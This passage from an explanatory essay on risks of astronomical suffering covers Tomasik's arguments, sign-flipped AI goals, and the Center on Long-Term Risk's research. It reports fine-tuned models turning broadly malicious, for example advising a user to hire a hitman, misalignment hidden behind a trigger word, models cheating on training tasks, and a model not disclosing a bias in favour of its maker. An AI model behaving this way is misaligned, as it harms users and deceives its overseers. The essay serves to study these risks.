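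The parallel is strongest for learning, which is not the same as feeling. As the 2014 paper explains, dopamine in a trained animal spikes at the cue that predicts food, while the pleasure comes from eating it. The match between δ and dopamine is therefore good evidence that brains and programs learn in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that the programs enjoy or dislike anything.

Another objection is that our own brains are full of processes at least as complex as these programs, and we do not notice any of them suffering. Tomasik replies that we would not notice, because the processes have no access to the parts of the brain that speak and store memories. He cites midazolam, a sedative that stops memories from forming. German doctors reported that patients given the drug during endoscopies moaned and sometimes screamed, though most remembered nothing afterwards. Their reports are a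 good reason not to treat memory as the test of whether pain matters, but unlike those patients, the silent processes in our brains give no outward sign of suffering.

Even if simple programs feel something, it is hard to tell whether the feeling is good or bad. A programmer can often add the same amount to all of a program's rewards, making every negative reward positive, without changing the program's behaviour. In his essay on subroutines, Tomasik considers a program that searches for the shortest route on a map. It could be described as frustrated, because it spends nearly all its time without the answer, or as satisfied, because it makes constant progress. He has no settled way to choose between these descriptions. He is also "very undecided" about whether vast numbers of simple subroutines would matter a lot or hardly at all. He notes that, by similar reasoning, two electrons that repel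 each other "prefer" to be apart.

His forecast depends on this theory more for some sources of suffering than for others. The danger of spreading wild animals does not depend on it. The concern about simulations requires only that a sufficiently faithful digital copy of an animal could feel, which many people accept even though they would dismiss the idea that a search program could suffer. The argument about subroutines requires much more. Fairly simple processes must matter morally to some degree, their numbers must make up for their simplicity, and enough of what they feel must be bad. If Pearce is right that digital computers cannot feel at all, only the animals and any other biological minds could suffer.

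### Rescue missions and the 70 percent estimate

Tomasik estimates about a 70 percent chance that humans or their successors will cause more suffering than they prevent if they settle space. This is a personal judgement made without a model. It excludes happiness, so a person could accept it and still want to settle space for the sake of the happy lives. It also excludes any bargains that people who fear suffering might make with the settlers.

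The most hopeful way for settlement to reduce suffering would be Pearce's "cosmic rescue missions" to planets where wild creatures suffer. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that such missions would prevent more suffering than settlement causes. Nobody has found life elsewhere, and most of what exists may be bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone, and other people would be reluctant to pay for a mission that brought nothing back. Spreading suffering would be easier, because we already know that Earth's animals feel, and scattering capsules of life takes less skill than re-engineering an alien ecosystem. More planets could probably support life than already have it, and settlers could turn nearly any planet into computers. Even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and humanity were determined to help them, Tomasik would expect the extra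 computation to cause more suffering than the rescues prevented.

His estimate also assumes that people stay in charge, which he considers far from certain. Competition could favour ruthless agents over those that spend resources on leisure and friendship. Preventing this would probably require a single authority that could control the competition, cared about human values and kept those values stable while it redesigned itself. Caspar Oesterheld, whom Tomasik cites, suggested that even such an authority might fear alien rivals and build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals.

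In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tomasik rejected the argument that humanity should survive and settle space because wiser descendants could always stop if they found they were doing harm. He said that keeping options open is valuable mainly when you are the one who will choose, and he does not trust humanity to choose as he would. Humans in control of the future might endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders, or accept enormous s-risks in exchange for enormous benefits. His position in these comments is no softer than in the 2019 version of the essay, and he gives no new figure to replace the 70 percent. In *Why I don't write as much as I used to* (2022), he explains that he could read everything written about s-risks until about 2017, but only a small fraction by 2018–2021.

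### If aliens would settle space anyway

Suppose that another civilisation would take our region of space if we left it empty. Humans might then do good by getting there first, provided they were kinder than the aliens. Tomasik tests this with a simple calculation. He gives settlement under humane human values a score of −0.5 and any other settlement a score of −1. Q is the chance that humane values lose control of settlement from Earth, whether to a rogue AI or to competition. P is the chance that aliens settle the region if we do not. The expected scores are:

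- if Earth settles: −1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q), or −0.5 − 0.5Q;
- if Earth does not settle: −P.

Settling is better only if P is greater than 0.5 + 0.5Q. Tomasik tries Q = 0.5, which he thinks may be too low, and finds that P must exceed 0.75. At Q = 0.9, P must exceed 0.95. He finds it hard to be more than 75 percent sure that aliens would come, because we have seen no sign of any, though he mentions an argument that the chance is quite high.

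Every input is a guess, including the score for humane settlers. If they caused only a tenth as much suffering as other settlers, the threshold at Q = 0.5 would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. But humans might create minds more like our own than aliens would, and so more of what we recognise as suffering. If that made humane settlement worse than alien settlement, going first would not be justified at any value of P.

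Tomasik also varies the harm a rogue AI would do, and assumes that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. At Q = 0.5, the threshold would be 0.5 even if a rogue AI caused no suffering, and would rise towards 1 if the AI were more harmful. He treats the exercise as a reason to stay unsure whether settlement from Earth would be good or bad.

### When almost right is worse than wrong

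In *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, also on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost the intended ones rather than unrelated to ours. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an AI that people have tried to teach human values is specifically concerned with minds, and it may fill space with creatures much like us. If it was told to create as many happy beings as possible but misunderstood happiness slightly, it might create brains prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

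A far worse case is an AI that has a perfect description of human values but, because a single error reverses the sign, aims for whatever humans would most want to avoid. A more accurate description would make the outcome worse. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since engineers can guard against it with error-correcting memory and with independent teams that specify the goals separately. But people do make such mistakes. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to warn that an email asking for a password change was illegitimate, but typed "legitimate". The hackers who had sent the email got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

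A flipped sign in an AI's goal is especially bad for people who want to minimise something already rare. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Concern for suffering can then remove at most that millionth, whereas an AI with the sign reversed would produce the whole amount. On these numbers, values that oppose suffering do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic and does not adopt its conclusion. He still thinks concern for suffering is probably good among people who study these problems, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI.

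As a remedy, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An early AI should therefore not contain a full account of human values, especially the part that identifies what people dread more than dying. It should carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators have not approved. Reversing the sign of such a system's objective might still kill everyone, but it would not make the system pursue torment.

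Yudkowsky also considered a decoy. Designers could tell the AI that the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string appearing on a piece of paper, so that a reversed AI would fill the universe with harmless paper. He rejected this because the AI would notice that the event was at all likely only because of its own ranking, and would remove that ranking from its successors. His main proposal is harder to apply to language models, which learn what people fear from detailed accounts in human writing. Designers can no longer rely on the system's ignorance and would have to keep that knowledge out of its goals.

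In Tomasik's account, the risk of a near miss peaks somewhere between no alignment work and perfect alignment work. With none, near misses hardly ever happen because nobody is aiming at human values, and perfect work would prevent them entirely. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on, and he doesn't say which side that is. He also doesn't conclude that alignment work is harmful overall, since a near-miss AI might at least avoid the worst agonies, which a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid. He advises people who worry about near misses to support research on preventing them, which he expects to do more good than pushing the total amount of alignment work up or down.

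### Two reasons for optimism

Ben West, a writer in the effective altruism movement, has argued that most human cruelty is a by-product of convenience. People buy cheap chicken for the meat, not because they want the bird to suffer. As technology improves, people can get what they want without the suffering, so a richer and more capable civilisation should contain less of it.

History so far offers mixed support for this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that technology has enabled massive increases in suffering on Earth while plausibly improving the average human life. West can reply that factory farming is a stage on the way to something better. His argument is strong where people can see the victim and a painless substitute is cheap. It is weaker for subroutines, because the most convenient choice is whichever computation needs the fewest resources,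 and nobody may know that it suffers. It also doesn't address Tomasik's remarks about retribution, since a person who wants an enemy to suffer has no use for a painless substitute.

Another danger is that our values could become fixed as technology improves. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a paper released in July 2026, warns that successfully aligning powerful AI with present-day values could lock in our moral blind spots. West's forecast depends on people remaining free to change their habits as better options appear.

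Carl Shulman, who introduced Tomasik to the idea that subroutines might matter morally, accepts more of the picture but disputes the balance of pain and pleasure. Working processes might feel both, and many people would like to fill a galaxy with joy, while hardly anybody would deliberately fill one with misery. Even a slight bias towards creating pleasure on purpose could then outweigh all the incidental pain. Suppose a civilisation spent one percent of its energy on minds designed for bliss, which felt a thousand times as much per unit of energy as its ordinary processes. The bliss would be about ten times as great as the pain, even if every ordinary process suffered. In a short comment on the dialogue, Shulman said he would prefer the term "sentient subroutines".

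This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks pleasure can offset pain. Tomasik thinks it can't, at least when the pain is unbearable. His 70 percent figure is only about suffering, so both men could be right about the facts. The argument also depends on the builders' motives. Minds designed for agony could be as efficient as minds designed for bliss, so a reversed sign or a vindictive ruler would matter a great deal.

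### Why he would rather bargain than resist

Tomasik advises against trying to stop space settlement, and credits Shulman with changing his mind after he had first resisted cooperating with settlers. He expects somebody to develop the technology whatever its opponents do, and expects those who develop it to end up with most of the power. Opponents would have a tiny chance of stopping settlement completely. They would have a much better chance of preventing a fair share of the suffering if they offered to let settlers go ahead in return for safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or not running simulations that suffer. Cooperating would also turn out well if settlement reduced suffering after all, which he gives a 30 percent chance.

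Some bargains are possible already. If one donor plans to fund space settlement and another plans to fund opposition to it, they can instead give the money to something they both value. Tomasik compares such choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to betray, although they did retaliate. Nearly everyone wants to prevent suffering, but Tomasik worries that a hostile campaign could turn "suffering reducer" into an insult, much as the Unabomber's violence gave people a way to smear critics of technology.

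If the settlers will probably win anyway, people who fear suffering have little bargaining power, and nothing forces the winners to keep a promise made decades earlier. The bargain is most likely to hold if safeguards require little sacrifice and the settlers already have some sympathy for the aim of reducing suffering. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures of this kind, which lower the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without raising the other.

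In his forum comments, Tomasik says it is plausible that the effective altruism movement, which includes many of his friends, somewhat increases expected suffering in the far future. He does not campaign against it because he thinks friendliness between people with different values is good on the whole. But he recommends occasionally checking that you are not "massively harming your own values or being taken advantage of".

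## The Center on Long-Term Risk: from the argument about s-risks to experiments on AI models

CLR started from the same fears that Tomasik expressed in his essays, and much of its work now consists of experiments on language models. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out its founding argument in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They complained that people discuss the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, and so overlook futures in which humanity survives and vast numbers of beings suffer.

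CLR's definition of an s-risk has changed since then. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor still compared the suffering with all suffering on Earth so far, as Baumann does. The current text of the essay, last edited in 2019, requires the suffering to be significant compared with the future suffering that we expect and could influence. This definition is harder to apply because nobody knows how much suffering to expect. But under the older one, almost any civilisation that filled a galaxy would count as an s-risk, even if its only suffering came from ordinary accidents and illnesses.

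### When survival is a good bet

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets. A few of the possible futures are utopias, others mix great happiness with serious suffering, and some contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. A person's exchange rate is how much happiness they think is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Preventing extinction is good by their values only if they expect the future's ratio of happiness to suffering to be higher than that rate.

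As an example of an s-risk that leaves most of humanity's potential intact, the essay describes a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. If their feelings are equally intense, the ratio of happiness to suffering is ten billion to one. The happiness would outweigh the suffering at an exchange rate of a million to one, but not at a trillion to one. Under a lexical view it never would, as with Vinding's population of 10³².

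Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a ratio of a million to one. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high because it leaves almost no room for error about how the world works. If extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, they do expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, but they think most of that happiness comes from a few unlikely futures.

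A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a utopia with a million units of happiness and no suffering, and a 99 percent chance of a future with 10 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. The ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is about 500 to one, even though the future will almost certainly contain twice as much suffering as happiness. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 should therefore support survival, despite knowing that it will probably turn out badly.

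Althaus and Gloor therefore concede a lot to people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally. They still offer those people practical reasons to work on s-risks: a utopia needs nearly everything to go right, avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier, and very few people were trying to avoid them. However, Anthony DiGiovanni grants in the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which leaves less probability to remove.

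### Do many small chances add up?

Critics call the scenarios speculative. Althaus and Gloor answer that things could go wrong in many ways, and only one of them has to happen. They cite research by the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter, who found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen, and may even judge "A or B" less likely than A alone.

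The arithmetic is sound if the scenarios are independent. Ten scenarios with a 3 percent chance each give about a 26 percent chance that at least one will happen (1 − 0.97¹⁰). But many of CLR's scenarios share a premise. Suffering subroutines and simulated animals both require that digital minds can suffer. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the scenarios that depend on it will happen cannot exceed 10 percent, however many there are.

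Althaus and Gloor admit in a footnote that unplanned pleasure could add up in the same way. They reply that people highly value only a narrow range of lives, so an indifferent process is more likely to create something we would hate than something we would treasure. This is plausible if the lives we value are ones with friendship and purpose, but it is less convincing for somebody who values pleasure itself, because it gives no reason to think that accidents would produce more pain than pleasure.

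### Superintelligence as a cure and as a cause

Sotala and Gloor first look at suffering that a superintelligence could prevent, but only if it became a singleton, the highest decision-maker in the world. It could then stop competition from producing results that nobody wants, such as an economy of digital workers in which anxious minds outperform happy ones. It could also stop people from using new technology for cruelty, for example by creating an online game with huge numbers of conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt them.

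They then consider how a superintelligence could cause suffering, including not only the subroutines, simulations and near misses that Tomasik describes but also AIs whose goals sound reasonable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A classical utilitarian AI that took this literally might build settlement robots that suffer, if painless ones took longer to design. An AI instructed to give every living person a galaxy unconditionally would also give galaxies to sadists.

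Sotala and Gloor expect ordinary alignment research to reduce many of these risks. They also propose fallback goals for when it fails. Designers would give an AI a second, simpler goal, which would take over if the first did not pass certain safety checks. An unambitious goal is easier to specify and less likely to lead to disaster. The designers would still have to agree on the checks and make sure the AI switched goals when it should.

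Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligence with the fallback goal of reducing suffering would invite extortion. If there were other superintelligences, they could create large amounts of suffering to force it to do what they wanted. Any powerful agent known to care about suffering has the same weakness, including a compassionate human government.

### Why CLR concentrates on deliberate harm

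Extortion is one of several ways an agent might cause suffering on purpose. DiGiovanni's guide calls these agential s-risks and distinguishes them from incidental s-risks, which are side effects, and natural s-risks, which nobody causes. An indifferent AI would create suffering only where it was useful for something else, whereas one that wanted suffering, or wanted to frighten someone who cared about suffering, could devote its resources to producing it.

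DiGiovanni accepts that very few agents want to increase suffering for its own sake. But he points out that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so cruel people may be unusually good at gaining power. Many other people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. AIs could pick up similar attitudes from human writing, or from training that rewards harming a rival. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers have studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in general. They had not published the results.

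CLR's experimental work originally focused on conflict. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposed identifying the properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflicts, then testing current systems for them. *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that CLR has since widened its concern to spite, sadism and a taste for punishment outside conflict. CLR has also moved from measuring these traits to asking how they arise and how to prevent them. Its researchers say no single path to catastrophe stands out, so they look for findings that would be useful on many.

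### What insecure code taught a chatbot

CLR uses "persona" to mean a bundle of correlated traits that a language model can display. Models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together, so training a model to show one trait may bring out the others in the bundle.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Niels Warncke, one of the lead authors, works at CLR. The researchers trained the model further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, but it also changed in ways unrelated to programming.

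The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. One answer suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines that might make them feel woozy, and another suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent.

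The control experiments help explain the result. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained to obey harmful requests obeyed them but did not become broadly malicious. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the intent behind the examples. When the examples show a programmer secretly sabotaging a customer's software, the model seems to learn the programmer's bad character as well as the code.

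Training a model on number sequences can also have this effect. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue thousands of number sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting training data. The sequences often included numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on them, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

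In a later CLR case study, summarised on the center's *Research* page, the author trained GPT-4.1 on harmless expressions of unpopular taste in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original test questions 15.9 percent of the time. Nobody had instructed the models that wrote the training data to misbehave, and further tests indicated that the misalignment came from the unpopularity of the tastes. A company that screened its training data for dangerous content would probably have let this material through.

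Other teams have found the effect in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and in reasoning models such as Qwen3-32B. It is usually stronger in larger models. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. CLR researchers have helped test a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, but for hidden bias, which is very different from malice. The model gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its maker, than when the user was considering OpenAI. It mostly failed to disclose that the choice of company had influenced its estimate.

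Misaligned answers like those from GPT-4o do not show that a model has a goal of causing suffering. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, and caution that their tests may not predict harm in practical situations. Most of the retrained GPT-4o's answers were also acceptable. An s-risk would require a system that kept a cruel aim across very different circumstances while gaining enormous power.

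The experiments weaken the assumption that an AI would become malicious only if someone deliberately made it so. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, a language model is trained on a lot of text about cruelty, and these results show that it can start imitating cruel characters after further training that looks harmless. The change can also be hard to detect. In one version of the experiment, the model was misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger word, so a test without that word would have missed the problem.

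CLR's main remedy so far is inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it before using the model. In a toy example, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but went back to English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

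The technique reduces the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and Anthropic found that it also helps when models learn to cheat on their training tasks. But CLR's researchers reported in 2026 that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring out the trait. They reduced this effect by training on some safe examples without such prompts.

CLR notes that its account of personas fits models trained to follow instructions better than models trained by rewarding correct results. If future AIs get most of their character from being rewarded for correct results, what researchers learn from today's personas may not apply to them.

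### Making conflict less destructive

CLR's other main project studies bargaining between AIs, including the kind of extortion that makes fallback goals risky. Powerful AIs might be able to commit to a course of action in ways that humans cannot. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, gives the example of two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. If neither can see the other's commitment in time, they lock themselves into a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

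A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) for people who let representatives negotiate for them. The people agree to change their representatives' instructions in a way that cannot leave any of them worse off, without having to agree on what a fair deal would be or predict how the negotiations will go. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study versions that rely on promises, where the other side can tell afterwards if a promise was broken.

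A surrogate goal is one way to apply this to extortion. An AI that cares about suffering could make itself care just as much about something harmless, such as the deletion of a meaningless number. An extorter could then threaten to delete the number instead of threatening to cause suffering, and would get concessions just as often. If the AI refused and the extorter carried out the threat, the number would be deleted and nobody would suffer.

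However, agents may bargain differently once they know that conflict will be milder. Suppose two AIs face a 20 percent chance of a conflict in which each would lose 100, so each has an expected loss of 20. They agree on a less destructive way to fight, in which each would lose 40. If nothing else changes, the expected loss falls to 8. But both now have less to lose if bargaining fails, so they may demand more. If this raises the chance of conflict to 60 percent, the expected loss becomes 24, which is worse than without the agreement. The agreement helps them only if the chance of conflict stays below 50 percent.

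The guarantee in the definition holds the original strategies fixed, so it does not rule this out. Someone mainly concerned with suffering might still prefer the 60 percent chance if the milder conflict used surrogate goals, because the threats would have no victims. But the AIs would have reason to refuse the arrangement.

In 2026, CLR listed higher demands as one of three reasons an AI might turn down a safe Pareto improvement. Another is that accepting one could make an AI look aggressive, as though it expected to need protection from the results of its own demands. The third is that there may be many such improvements, and each side may hold out for the one it likes best. CLR's researchers have worked out conditions under which these reasons no longer apply, but the conditions include assumptions about what the AIs believe about each other.

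CLR thinks that advanced AIs will probably use such agreements, and a superintelligence could presumably find them by itself. CLR still works on them because it worries that humans or early AIs could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. CLR wants to find such mistakes early and persuade AI companies to avoid them. The case for this work depends on whether choices made now will still bind much more capable systems later, which is hard to test on today's models.

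### A small organisation with doubts about its own interventions

CLR has few people for work on this scale. It began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and spent $28,422 in 2014, according to its *Transparency* page. It was part of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation until the end of 2021, when its operations moved to an independent British charity. For 2026 it sought $400,000 in donations to help it expand and keep a year's reserves. It planned to hire one to three researchers for experiments, one for conceptual work and a community coordinator. Its executive director left the post in January 2025, and its research director left that August.

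The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported in its *Summer Update 2026* that it would narrow its experiments to malevolent personas. It now lists the work of Betley and colleagues under an agenda called "Preventing Malevolent AI". Six of its eight summer fellows were studying personas and one was studying safe Pareto improvements, where CLR says "very limited capacity" is holding up progress. It ran a four-week online course in August to find more people for that work. It has also begun building a test of how well AI models reason about safe Pareto improvements, so that it can hand some of the research over to the models.

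CLR takes seriously the possibility that its own interventions could increase suffering. DiGiovanni shares Tomasik's worry that alignment research could lead to near misses, and adds that successful alignment research could give a cruel ruler control of a powerful AI. In its 2025 review, CLR said it was studying when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, and when it would be safe to apply its research on personas. Much of this work is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how far it has progressed.

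*Bracketing Cluelessness*, which CLR lists among its research for 2025, takes up the problem of cluelessness, which Vinding answers with an ethics of virtue. Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé argue for setting aside the effects that nobody can judge and deciding by the rest. They conclude that this favours helping those alive in the near term over trying to shape the far future. Clifton is CLR's former executive director, and DiGiovanni leads its work on safe Pareto improvements.
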